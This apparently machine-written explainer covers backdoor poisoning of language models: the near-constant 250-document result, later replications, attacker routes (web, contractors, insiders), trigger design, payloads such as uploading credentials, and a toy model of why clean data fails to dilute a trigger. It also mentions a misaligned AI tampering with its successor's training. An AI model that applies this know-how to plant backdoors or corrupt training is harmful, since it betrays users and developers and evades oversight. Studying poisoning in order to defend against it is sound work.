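# Data poisoning of large language models: why a few planted documents can be enough, and how models can be made to reveal the trigger

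## What data poisoning, backdoors and triggers are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds chosen examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden unless the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. What the model does when the trigger is present is called the payload. A payload can be as harmless as a switch to another language or as serious as running the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

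*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces backdoor attacks to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a class they chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class and assigned any picture with the patch to it. Other poisoning attacks use no trigger. Some make a model worse at everything, and others change its answer on a handful of particular inputs. Backdoors are harder to notice than general damage. In language models, the payload can be any text or, if the model operates tools, any action.

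### How training text becomes behaviour

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that come next in the training text more probable.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, and most of its text comes from the public web. Larger models are trained on more text. A common rule, called "Chinchilla-optimal" training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model trained in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had 13 billion parameters, so it was trained on 260 billion tokens.

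Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training strengthens those that score well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this whole sequence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* to build small agents that type commands into a terminal. Each stage uses different data from different people, so each gives an attacker a different way to poison the model. Developers can also fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, by training a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter.

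Planting a backdoor takes no special machinery. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, write out the fine-tuning case. The training set joins a clean set $\mathcal{D}_c$ to a poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_p$, in which triggered prompts come with the responses the attacker wants, and training minimises one loss over both:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,r)\sim \mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p}\left[-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})\right]$$

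Here $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token $r_t$ of the response $r$, given the prompt $c$ and the earlier response tokens $r_{<t}$. The formula doesn't depend on where an example came from, so a poisoned pair affects the weights in the same way as a clean one.

### The definition of a backdoor

Shen and colleagues also give a formal definition. It uses two yes-or-no tests. $\Phi(c)=1$ if the prompt $c$ is of the sort the attacker has in mind, and $\Psi(r)=1$ if the response $r$ shows the payload. Write $s$ for the trigger and $c \oplus s$ for the prompt with the trigger attached. The model has a backdoor if, averaging over prompts with $\Phi(c)=1$,

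$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c\oplus s)}[\Psi(r)] \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}[\Psi(r)] \le \lambda, \qquad 1 \ge \alpha \gg \lambda \ge 0.$$

The payload appears at a rate of at least α when the trigger is present and at most λ when it is absent, where α is much larger than λ.

In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The prompts are English texts, the trigger is a short nonsense phrase, and Ψ checks whether the continuation is in German. If it is German 95% of the time after the phrase and 1% of the time otherwise, the definition holds with α = 0.95 and λ = 0.01. A model that always wrote German would fail only the second condition, and an ordinary model that continued in English would fail only the first.

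The second condition also takes work from the attacker, because a model trained on too much poisoned data may start showing the payload even without the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the models in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, on the same instructions twice, once with the trigger and the payload, and once without the trigger and with a normal answer. The fine-tuning experiments in *SilentCall* (2026), on backdoors in tool-using agents, support the idea that clean data helps hide a backdoor. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that had acquired the backdoor showed the payload on 2% or fewer of untriggered prompts.

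### Measuring a backdoor

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the payload. It estimates α. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which the model does not show it, and estimates 1 − λ. For near-trigger accuracy, a stricter test, the tester inserts a string that resembles the trigger but is not identical to it, and counts how often the model still behaves normally.

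Souly and colleagues used poisoned data to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded 96% of the time. The model never misbehaved on plain prompts (100% clean accuracy), but a string similar to the trigger set it off about 7% of the time (93% near-trigger accuracy). This is a weakness for the attacker, because a tester who comes close to the trigger may still activate the backdoor.

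Deciding whether a response shows the payload can be easy (German is easy to recognise) or can need a second language model as judge, whose mistakes then enter the ASR. For a backdoor whose payload is gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity instead. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low and random tokens score very high. The experimenters compared continuations with and without the trigger, and took a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. This is a measure of how garbled the text became, so one cannot set it beside an ASR as though both were percentages.

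A similar caution applies to Pass@32, the measure that Hu and colleagues report for their agents. They sample 32 answers to each prompt and count a success if at least one contains the payload. If the payload appears in 2% of single answers to a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 independent tries is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, and an attacker needs the command to run only once. That reasoning is sound, but the resulting figures are much higher than single-answer rates would be.

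Researchers also disagree on how often an attack must succeed to count as a backdoor, since the definition leaves α open. *SilentCall* counts a backdoor as installed only if its ASR is at least 90%. Hu and colleagues describe one as persisting when its Pass@32 is 1.4%, compared with 0% without the trigger. Both usages fit the inequalities but describe very different risks.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

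Developers test a model by giving it prompts and scoring the answers. Unless one of the prompts contains the trigger, the test measures only how the model behaves without it, which is when a backdoored model is supposed to look normal. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model (an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters) with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues found the same for their agents, and conclude that a capability test on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor. Safety tests can give false assurance for the same reason, since a model that refuses every harmful request in the test set may comply with all of them once the trigger is added.

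Trying random strings is not a practical way to find a trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences. By contrast, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a political slant that poisoning has spread through all of a model's answers is fairly easy to find, because an evaluator can ask about politics repeatedly.

Backdoors sometimes leave traces. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their models deviated strongly on tests of truthfulness, and that poisoned models could become easy to jailbreak, so that many kinds of adversarial prompts, not just the trigger, got past their safety training. However, most of those models had trained on data that was 10% poison, a very high proportion compared with pretraining attacks.

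### Who the attacker is

An attacker's options depend mostly on which data they can reach. An outsider can post text on the web and hope that it ends up in a pretraining set. Hu and colleagues imagine an outsider who can only add documents and does not know the model's design, the other training data, or the format in which the finished agent will receive its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters.

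A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data is much closer to the finished product. Developers often buy this data from outside firms, which an adversary could infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that the practicality of this route has been studied less than web poisoning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis of attacks on coding agents, also considers suppliers who deliver poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Anyone who builds on such a checkpoint starts with a model that already contains the backdoor.

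An insider, who works for the developer, can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that post-training data gets less scrutiny than web text, because companies expect outsiders to tamper with the web and may underestimate their own staff. Hu and colleagues call post-training data "usually privately curated and safe". These views can be reconciled, because private curation keeps outsiders out but does little to stop insiders. Outsiders can still influence post-training if a company trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings, because a group of users can coax a model into bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

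The same adversary may use several of these routes. A state could plant many poisoned files in public code repositories and also recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but they also list terrorist groups and, more speculatively, a misaligned AI system that tampers with its successor's training.

### What can serve as a trigger

A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that practically never occurs in normal text. Hu and colleagues used a run of ten unusual full stops from East Asian typography. The rarity keeps the backdoor from being activated by accident, but it also means that someone has to place the string where the model will read it, such as on a web page that an agent visits. This resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Unlike an injected prompt, a trigger does not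 have to state what the attacker wants, so it can be a meaningless string that affects only the poisoned model.

An ordinary-string trigger is innocuous text that occurs naturally in the setting the attacker is targeting. The example from Hu and colleagues is any file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. An agent working on that company's machines would encounter such paths during normal requests, with no further action from the attacker. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model had a Pass@32 of 92.2% on paths that had appeared in the poison and 92.0% on paths that had not, so it had learned the general pattern rather than particular paths. A defender can delete strange punctuation from an agent's input but not file paths, because the agent needs them to do its work.

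The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues requires a trigger to be rare in the normal operating environment, so that users do not become suspicious. A company-specific path does not fit this older definition well, because it is common in the target's environment. It is rare nearly everywhere else, probably including the tests that a developer runs before release. With such a trigger, users can also set off the backdoor themselves. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes triggers that the attacker supplies from common words that users type. In the second case the users are the victims, because they ask an innocent question and get propaganda.

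A trigger can be a topic or a writing style as well as a fixed string. Some of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues built activate when a prompt states the current year, is written in a slangy style, or is about a certain famous person. In one variant, the poisoned prompts referred to a politician only by titles and descriptions, and the trigger at test time was his plain name, which never appeared in the poisoned training data. An attacker can also require several triggers at once. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, notes that this sharply reduces accidental activations.

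### Poison count and poison rate

An attack's poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data, and its poison rate is their share of that data. Converting between the two requires knowing the size of the dataset. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a rate of 1% meant 100 examples in one dataset, 133 in another and 200 in a third. In pretraining, researchers usually measure the rate in tokens, so the conversion also depends on the length of the poisoned documents. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, came to 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each.

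Research before late 2025 mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. An influential 2024 pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues set this at 0.1%, and *Lethe* describes a fine-tuning attack that poisons 3%. Some studies gave a number instead, such as a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues that used 100 poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues observe that earlier work on post-training attacks often gave only the percentage, and never examined what happens as the mixture of clean and poisoned data varies.

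If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the growth of models would be enough to stop most of them. Suppose that share is 0.1% and a poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long, the average in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues. With Chinchilla-optimal training, an attacker would then need about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion. The far larger models that companies sell would require millions. Souly and colleagues tested the fixed-share assumption directly and found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried.

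## The experiments that found a near-constant number of poisoned documents

To test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, an experimenter has to add clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Earlier pretraining work had not done this. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the source of the 0.1% figure, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, so a given number of poisoned documents was always the same share of the data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and gave larger models more text, as developers do.

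### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, which made 12 combinations of model size and document count. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, with each of the three counts, which added 12 more. They trained each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

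The payload was gibberish, as in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. Such a backdoor does little harm beyond spoiling an answer, but experimenters can measure it on a pretrained model that has had no further training. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers could not be detected at this stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. The team tested each model on 300 held-out text excerpts and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

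With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor. With 250, models of every size did, and their perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic's own account of the experiments, the 600-million-parameter model was the slowest to learn from 250 documents. Its perplexity began to rise only about three quarters of the way through training and finished about 240 above normal, while that of the three larger models rose by roughly 400 to 500. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor sooner than the smallest even though it read more than 20 times as much clean text, so clean data did not appear to dilute the poison. With 500 documents, the four models' learning curves nearly overlap.

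Within a single model size, the backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, even when the amount of clean text differed. The poison was spread evenly through training, so a model in a 500-document run reached its 125th poisoned document a quarter of the way through, and a model in a 250-document run reached it halfway through, after twice as much clean text. In both kinds of run, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Runs with only 100 poisoned documents probably failed because training ended just before the backdoor would have started to form. The 600-million-parameter model needed more, somewhere between 150 and 250, but the number was about the same whether it trained on half, all or double the standard amount of text.

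### The arithmetic of count and rate

The poisoned documents in these experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the number of tokens in the dataset gives the poison rate. The table shows this rate alongside the number of documents an attacker would need if the rate had to stay fixed. Its last row extrapolates to 15 trillion tokens, far more than the team trained any model on.

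| Training tokens | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | Documents needed at a fixed 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 600 million | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 71 |
| 40 billion | 2 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 | 240 |
| 140 billion | 7 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 | 830 |
| 260 billion | 13 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 1,550 |
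| 15 trillion | larger than any tested | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million | 89,000 |

Comparing 250 documents with 155,000 is somewhat unfair to the older work. Zhang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.1% for most of their attacks but found that 0.001% was enough to make models produce gibberish, so the table includes a column for that rate. But even the lower rate underestimates the number of documents needed for the smallest model and overestimates it for the largest. It implies 71 documents for the smallest, where 100 failed, and about 1,550 for the largest, where 250 were enough.

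The comparison also works without an earlier estimate. Suppose 250 documents were only just enough for the 600-million-parameter model, and success depended on the poisoned share of the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model had 260/12 times as much data, so it would have needed about 5,400 documents.

### Changing the mixture in a half-trained model

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so the team ran its ablations (experiments that vary one factor at a time) on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its developers have published copies saved throughout training, so the team could start from the halfway point and continue with poisoned data. The payload in these experiments was a switch from English to German. Unlike producing gibberish, this requires the model to keep writing sensible text while changing language.

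In one set of runs, training continued for 300 steps at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Each step used 1,024 text sequences, so a run included roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned sequences, depending on the rate. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates took longer to reach that number and trained on more clean text along the way.

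The arrangement of the poison mattered somewhat more. A batch is the group of training examples used to compute a single update to the model's weights. The team inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth, and filled 10%, 25% or 50% of it with poisoned sequences. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly affected how many poisoned sequences the attack needed, but it needed more when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that denser batches use up more poisoned sequences in each update.

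Another of their experiments fits this idea. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 ordinary batches and trained each version on ten batches consisting entirely of poison, with the same learning rate each time (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). All three versions had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. But four such batches contain more than 4,000 sequences, so 250 is not the number that every attack needs. Counts are comparable only between experiments that spread the poison in similar ways. This matters little for documents scattered across the web, since two of them will seldom land in the same batch.

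The team then trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline varied between mixtures, but Souly and colleagues declined to infer a rule from only three. In the version poisoned near the end of pretraining, clean training also made the model's response more selective, which would help an attacker. The model quickly stopped reacting to some strings that merely resembled the trigger, while its response to the real trigger faded only gradually.

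Training aimed at the payload worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. For a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. This test favors the defender, because the examples directly contradict what the backdoor does. The comparison is reasonable for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests. But a developer is less likely to have examples that contradict an unusual payload.

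### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. They also added ordinary instructions, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

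GPT-3.5-turbo behaved the same way when the team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and at each size the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. Unlocking harmful answers took more examples with GPT-3.5-turbo than with Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains the model.

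To see how close to constant the number was, the team used a program that searches for simple formulas to fit the results. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, it found

$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n) = 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

As β increases, $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks towards zero, and the dataset size n loses its influence. Solving for an attack success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. With a hundred times as much data, the attacker would need three or four more examples. The formula is only a rough description. The success rate it gives can never exceed 86%, although at least one of the Llama models reached 96%, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could fit about as well. The corresponding formula for the Pythia runs doesn't contain n.

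Other features of the training had a much larger effect than the quantity of clean data. Raising the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. Placing all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor, which had nearly disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but late poison had little effect if the rate declined during training, as is common.

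The team could not explain one result. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left a backdoor that later clean training did not completely remove, but 20 at the end failed to create one. An attacker needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when 1,000 clean examples came first instead of 10,000, so the amount of clean data does affect the number required in this case. It seems earlier fine-tuning can make a backdoor harder to learn, but an attacker whose examples are shuffled in with everyone else's would not notice this effect.

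Fine-tuning lowered Llama's scores on standard tests, but the poison doesn't appear to be the cause. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 95%, a poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without poison 50%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

### What "near-constant" means

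The claim is that, for a given payload and training method, the number of poisoned documents needed barely increases as the dataset and the model grow. Other backdoors may need more or fewer than 250 documents, and even this one may need fewer. The team tried 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the results show only that the threshold for reliable gibberish lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

The main comparison can't show on its own whether clean data has no effect in pretraining, because model size and dataset size increase together. Souly and colleagues allow that clean data might weaken the poison a little, while larger models make up for it by learning from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the usual text help to separate the two effects, because they vary the clean data fourfold while the model size stays the same. The three Pythia checkpoints cover a similar range. Beyond that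 range, the evidence for a single model size comes from fine-tuning. This matters because developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and none of the 72 models went beyond 40.

It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because the main experiments used poisoned documents that were all of a similar kind. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". That would work if the number of tokens matters. But if the model needs many separate updates on the poison, as the Pythia experiments suggest, one long page might work less well than 250 short ones, depending on how the developer splits it up for training.

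Souly and colleagues state three limits to their study. They tested a narrow set of simple payloads and leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. They also did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they never demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant. Anthropic adds that earlier research had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes data-pipeline poisoning of agents more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Agent experiments by Hu and colleagues give some reason for that caution. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about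 100 million tokens, and with a rare-string trigger their largest agent still had a Pass@32 of only 10.5% after post-training, though an ordinary-string trigger raised it to 92.7%.

The finding also applies only to behaviour that depends on a trigger. Poison can also make a model worse in general, and that damage still depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens was corrupted, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase approximately followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$, where C and a depend on the model's size and how far training has progressed. Under this law, adding clean data reduces the damage from a fixed quantity of poison. This is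 consistent with the backdoor experiments, because a backdoored model's perplexity on ordinary text can stay normal while its response to the trigger changes completely.

### Later tests by other groups

Several groups have since varied the poison and the clean data in fine-tuning, and most of their results agree with the original. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) studied an attack whose poisoned examples contain no harmful text and only teach the model to answer triggered requests with a word of agreement. After agreeing, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters went on to give harmful answers, with success rates of up to about 80%. The effect levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples for both models and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned the word of agreement but usually stopped there, so the number of poisoned examples predicted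 when a model would learn the trained response but not how much harm would follow.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a different payload, which makes the model reproduce its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced between 6.5% and 7.5% of the data nearly word for word, whether the dataset contained 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed close to 6% over the same range. Without poison, neither model exceeded 2%. The dataset grew only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence than the hundredfold range in the original experiments, but the behaviour is closer to what an attacker would want.

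The most systematic replication is in *SilentCall*, whose backdoor makes an agent upload the user's credentials. Its 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model independently varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Even 750 were too few when they made up 49% of the dataset, which is hard to explain if success depends on the proportion of poisoned data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with the poison rate. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss ended with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

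That threshold is more than ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similarly high threshold for models with a concealed loyalty to one party. The backdoor appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 poisoned examples, and the model's behaviour changed little when the poison rate fell from 12.5% to 3.1%. More elaborate payloads may well need more examples, as Souly and colleagues suspected. But these experiments don't show that the payload caused the difference, because their models and training settings also differ, and changing the learning rate alone moved the GPT-3.5-turbo threshold more than fourfold.

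All of these replications concern fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiments could not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow. The evidence for the central pretraining result still comes mainly from the original 72 models.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that clean data makes no difference, with an experiment in which adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to prompts containing a certain name. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary number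 lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name was present, and never otherwise. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 when mixed with 100,000 clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues also review cases in which clean data does weaken poison. In work by Rando and Tramèr on models trained from human preference ratings, a backdoor meant to unlock all harmful requests failed to form when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Souly and colleagues note that this study did not examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so it is unclear whether the share or the count was too small. In the number-list experiments, adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. But in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor still formed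 even though there was only about one poisoned document for every billion tokens.

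## Why more clean data does not dilute a planted trigger

Training minimises an average over the whole dataset. Adding clean data makes a fixed number of poisoned documents a smaller part of that average, but it does not dilute the trigger, because a language model makes a separate prediction for each context. If a nonsense string occurs 250 times in the training data and gibberish follows it every time, those 250 documents are the only evidence about what comes after the string. Another trillion tokens of ordinary text do not contradict that evidence, because the string does not appear in them.

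One candidate explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does not correct the association. Souly and colleagues suggest a second, that learning depends on how many gradient steps (updates to the weights) include poison, a number that extra clean data does not reduce. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution that does occur. All three explanations could be true at once, but the evidence is uneven. Souly and colleagues never varied how often clean text contained the trigger, so support for the first explanation comes mostly from theory and from research on memorisation. Their experiments with densely poisoned batches fit the second, which they still call a hypothesis. Fine-tuning experiments have tested whether larger models are easier to poison, but not why.

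### A toy model with one weight

As a simplified illustration, suppose that a single weight $w$ affects the model's predictions only when the trigger is present, and that the model then produces the payload with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The weight starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. Each training step that includes poison raises $w$ by $\eta(1-\sigma(w))$, which is the gradient-descent update for the loss $-\log\sigma(w)$ with learning rate $\eta$. A step on clean text does not change $w$, because the trigger is absent.

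Treating the number of poisoned steps $n$ as continuous gives

$$\frac{dw}{dn} = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{w}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w + e^{w} - 1 = \eta n.$$

A success rate of 95% requires $w = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, which makes the left-hand side about 20.9. With $\eta = 0.5$, that takes about 42 poisoned steps. The equation doesn't include the number of clean steps, so the number of poisoned steps needed is the same with a thousand clean steps or a billion.

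Starting at 50% favors the attacker, since a normal model rarely produces gibberish. If the weight starts at −10 instead, the payload has an initial probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the attacker needs about 64 steps. The lower start adds few steps because the update is largest when the payload is least likely.

The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning results behaves similarly. One can rearrange it as

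$$\ln\frac{0.86}{\text{ASR}} = 0.86^{\beta}\,\ln n,$$

where $n$ is now the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. The dataset size sets only the starting value, $\ln n$, and each poisoned example removes 14% of what remains. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate therefore grows roughly as $\log\log n$, which is almost no growth at all.

### What brings dilution back

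The toy model also shows when clean data would matter. The table gives the payload probability that 250 poisoned documents produce under various changes to the training, with $\eta = 0.5$.

| Change to the toy model | Payload probability after the trigger |
|---|---|
| None (one poisoned document per poisoned step) | 99% |
| Weight decay of 0.001% per step, 100,000 steps in total | 97% |
| The same decay, 1 million steps | 86% |
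| The same decay, 10 million steps | about 63% |
| 250 clean documents also contain the trigger | about 50% |
| 2,500 clean documents also contain the trigger | about 9% |
| Ten poisoned documents in each poisoned step | 92% |
| Fifty poisoned documents in each poisoned step | 73% |

Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks every weight slightly at every training step, including steps with no poisoned document. The trigger's weight settles where the push from one poisoned document equals the shrinkage before the next. A longer run with the same number of poisoned documents spaces them further apart, so the weight settles lower. More clean data therefore does dilute the trigger, but slowly. Real training can use stronger decay than this. Halder and colleagues, for example, chose settings for their language models that shrink a weight by about 0.003% to 0.006% per step at the peak learning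 rate. However, no weight in a real network belongs to the trigger alone, and clean text may keep rebuilding the weights it shares with the backdoor.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows this kind of threshold in models that learn by matching related pairs, such as images and captions. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million examples. With 75, it worked up to about a million and weakened at two and three million. In this experiment, dilution weakened the attack only when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum needed. In the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues poisoned near the end of pretraining, the backdoor declined approximately logarithmically during clean training, so each further tenfold increase in clean steps removed about as much as the previous one.

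Clean documents that contain the trigger have a much stronger effect. Each one lowers the toy weight by $\eta\sigma(w)$, and the weight stops changing on average when $\sigma(w)$ equals the poisoned share of all documents containing the trigger. The success rate therefore depends on that share, not on the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If a string occurs naturally once per billion tokens, a dataset of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 clean occurrences, and 250 poisoned documents would give a success rate of about 49%. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15,000, and the rate would fall below 2%. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a string that nobody else writes.

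In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, ordinary-string triggers such as file paths did better than the rare string, although by this reasoning they should do worse. Competition from clean text therefore cannot be the only factor. The surrounding context may be part of the trigger, and a company's name in a file path that an agent is working on is much rarer than the name alone.

The packing result depends on an assumption about the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent, ten poisoned documents in a batch change the weights about ten times as much as one does, so packing makes little difference. Adam, which most developers of language models use, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which cancels much of that increase. (It would also cancel some of the slowdown as $w$ grows, so the toy model is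 only a rough guide to Adam.) The Pythia experiments with densely poisoned batches fit this account.

### Proofs about features that clean data does not use

Theorists had derived a version of the first explanation before anyone tested it on large language models. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) considers classifiers and a trigger that meets two conditions. The trigger leaves the features that clean data uses unchanged, and it switches on at least one feature that clean data does not use. A backdoor then exists that an attacker can plant with a poisoned set of size on the order of

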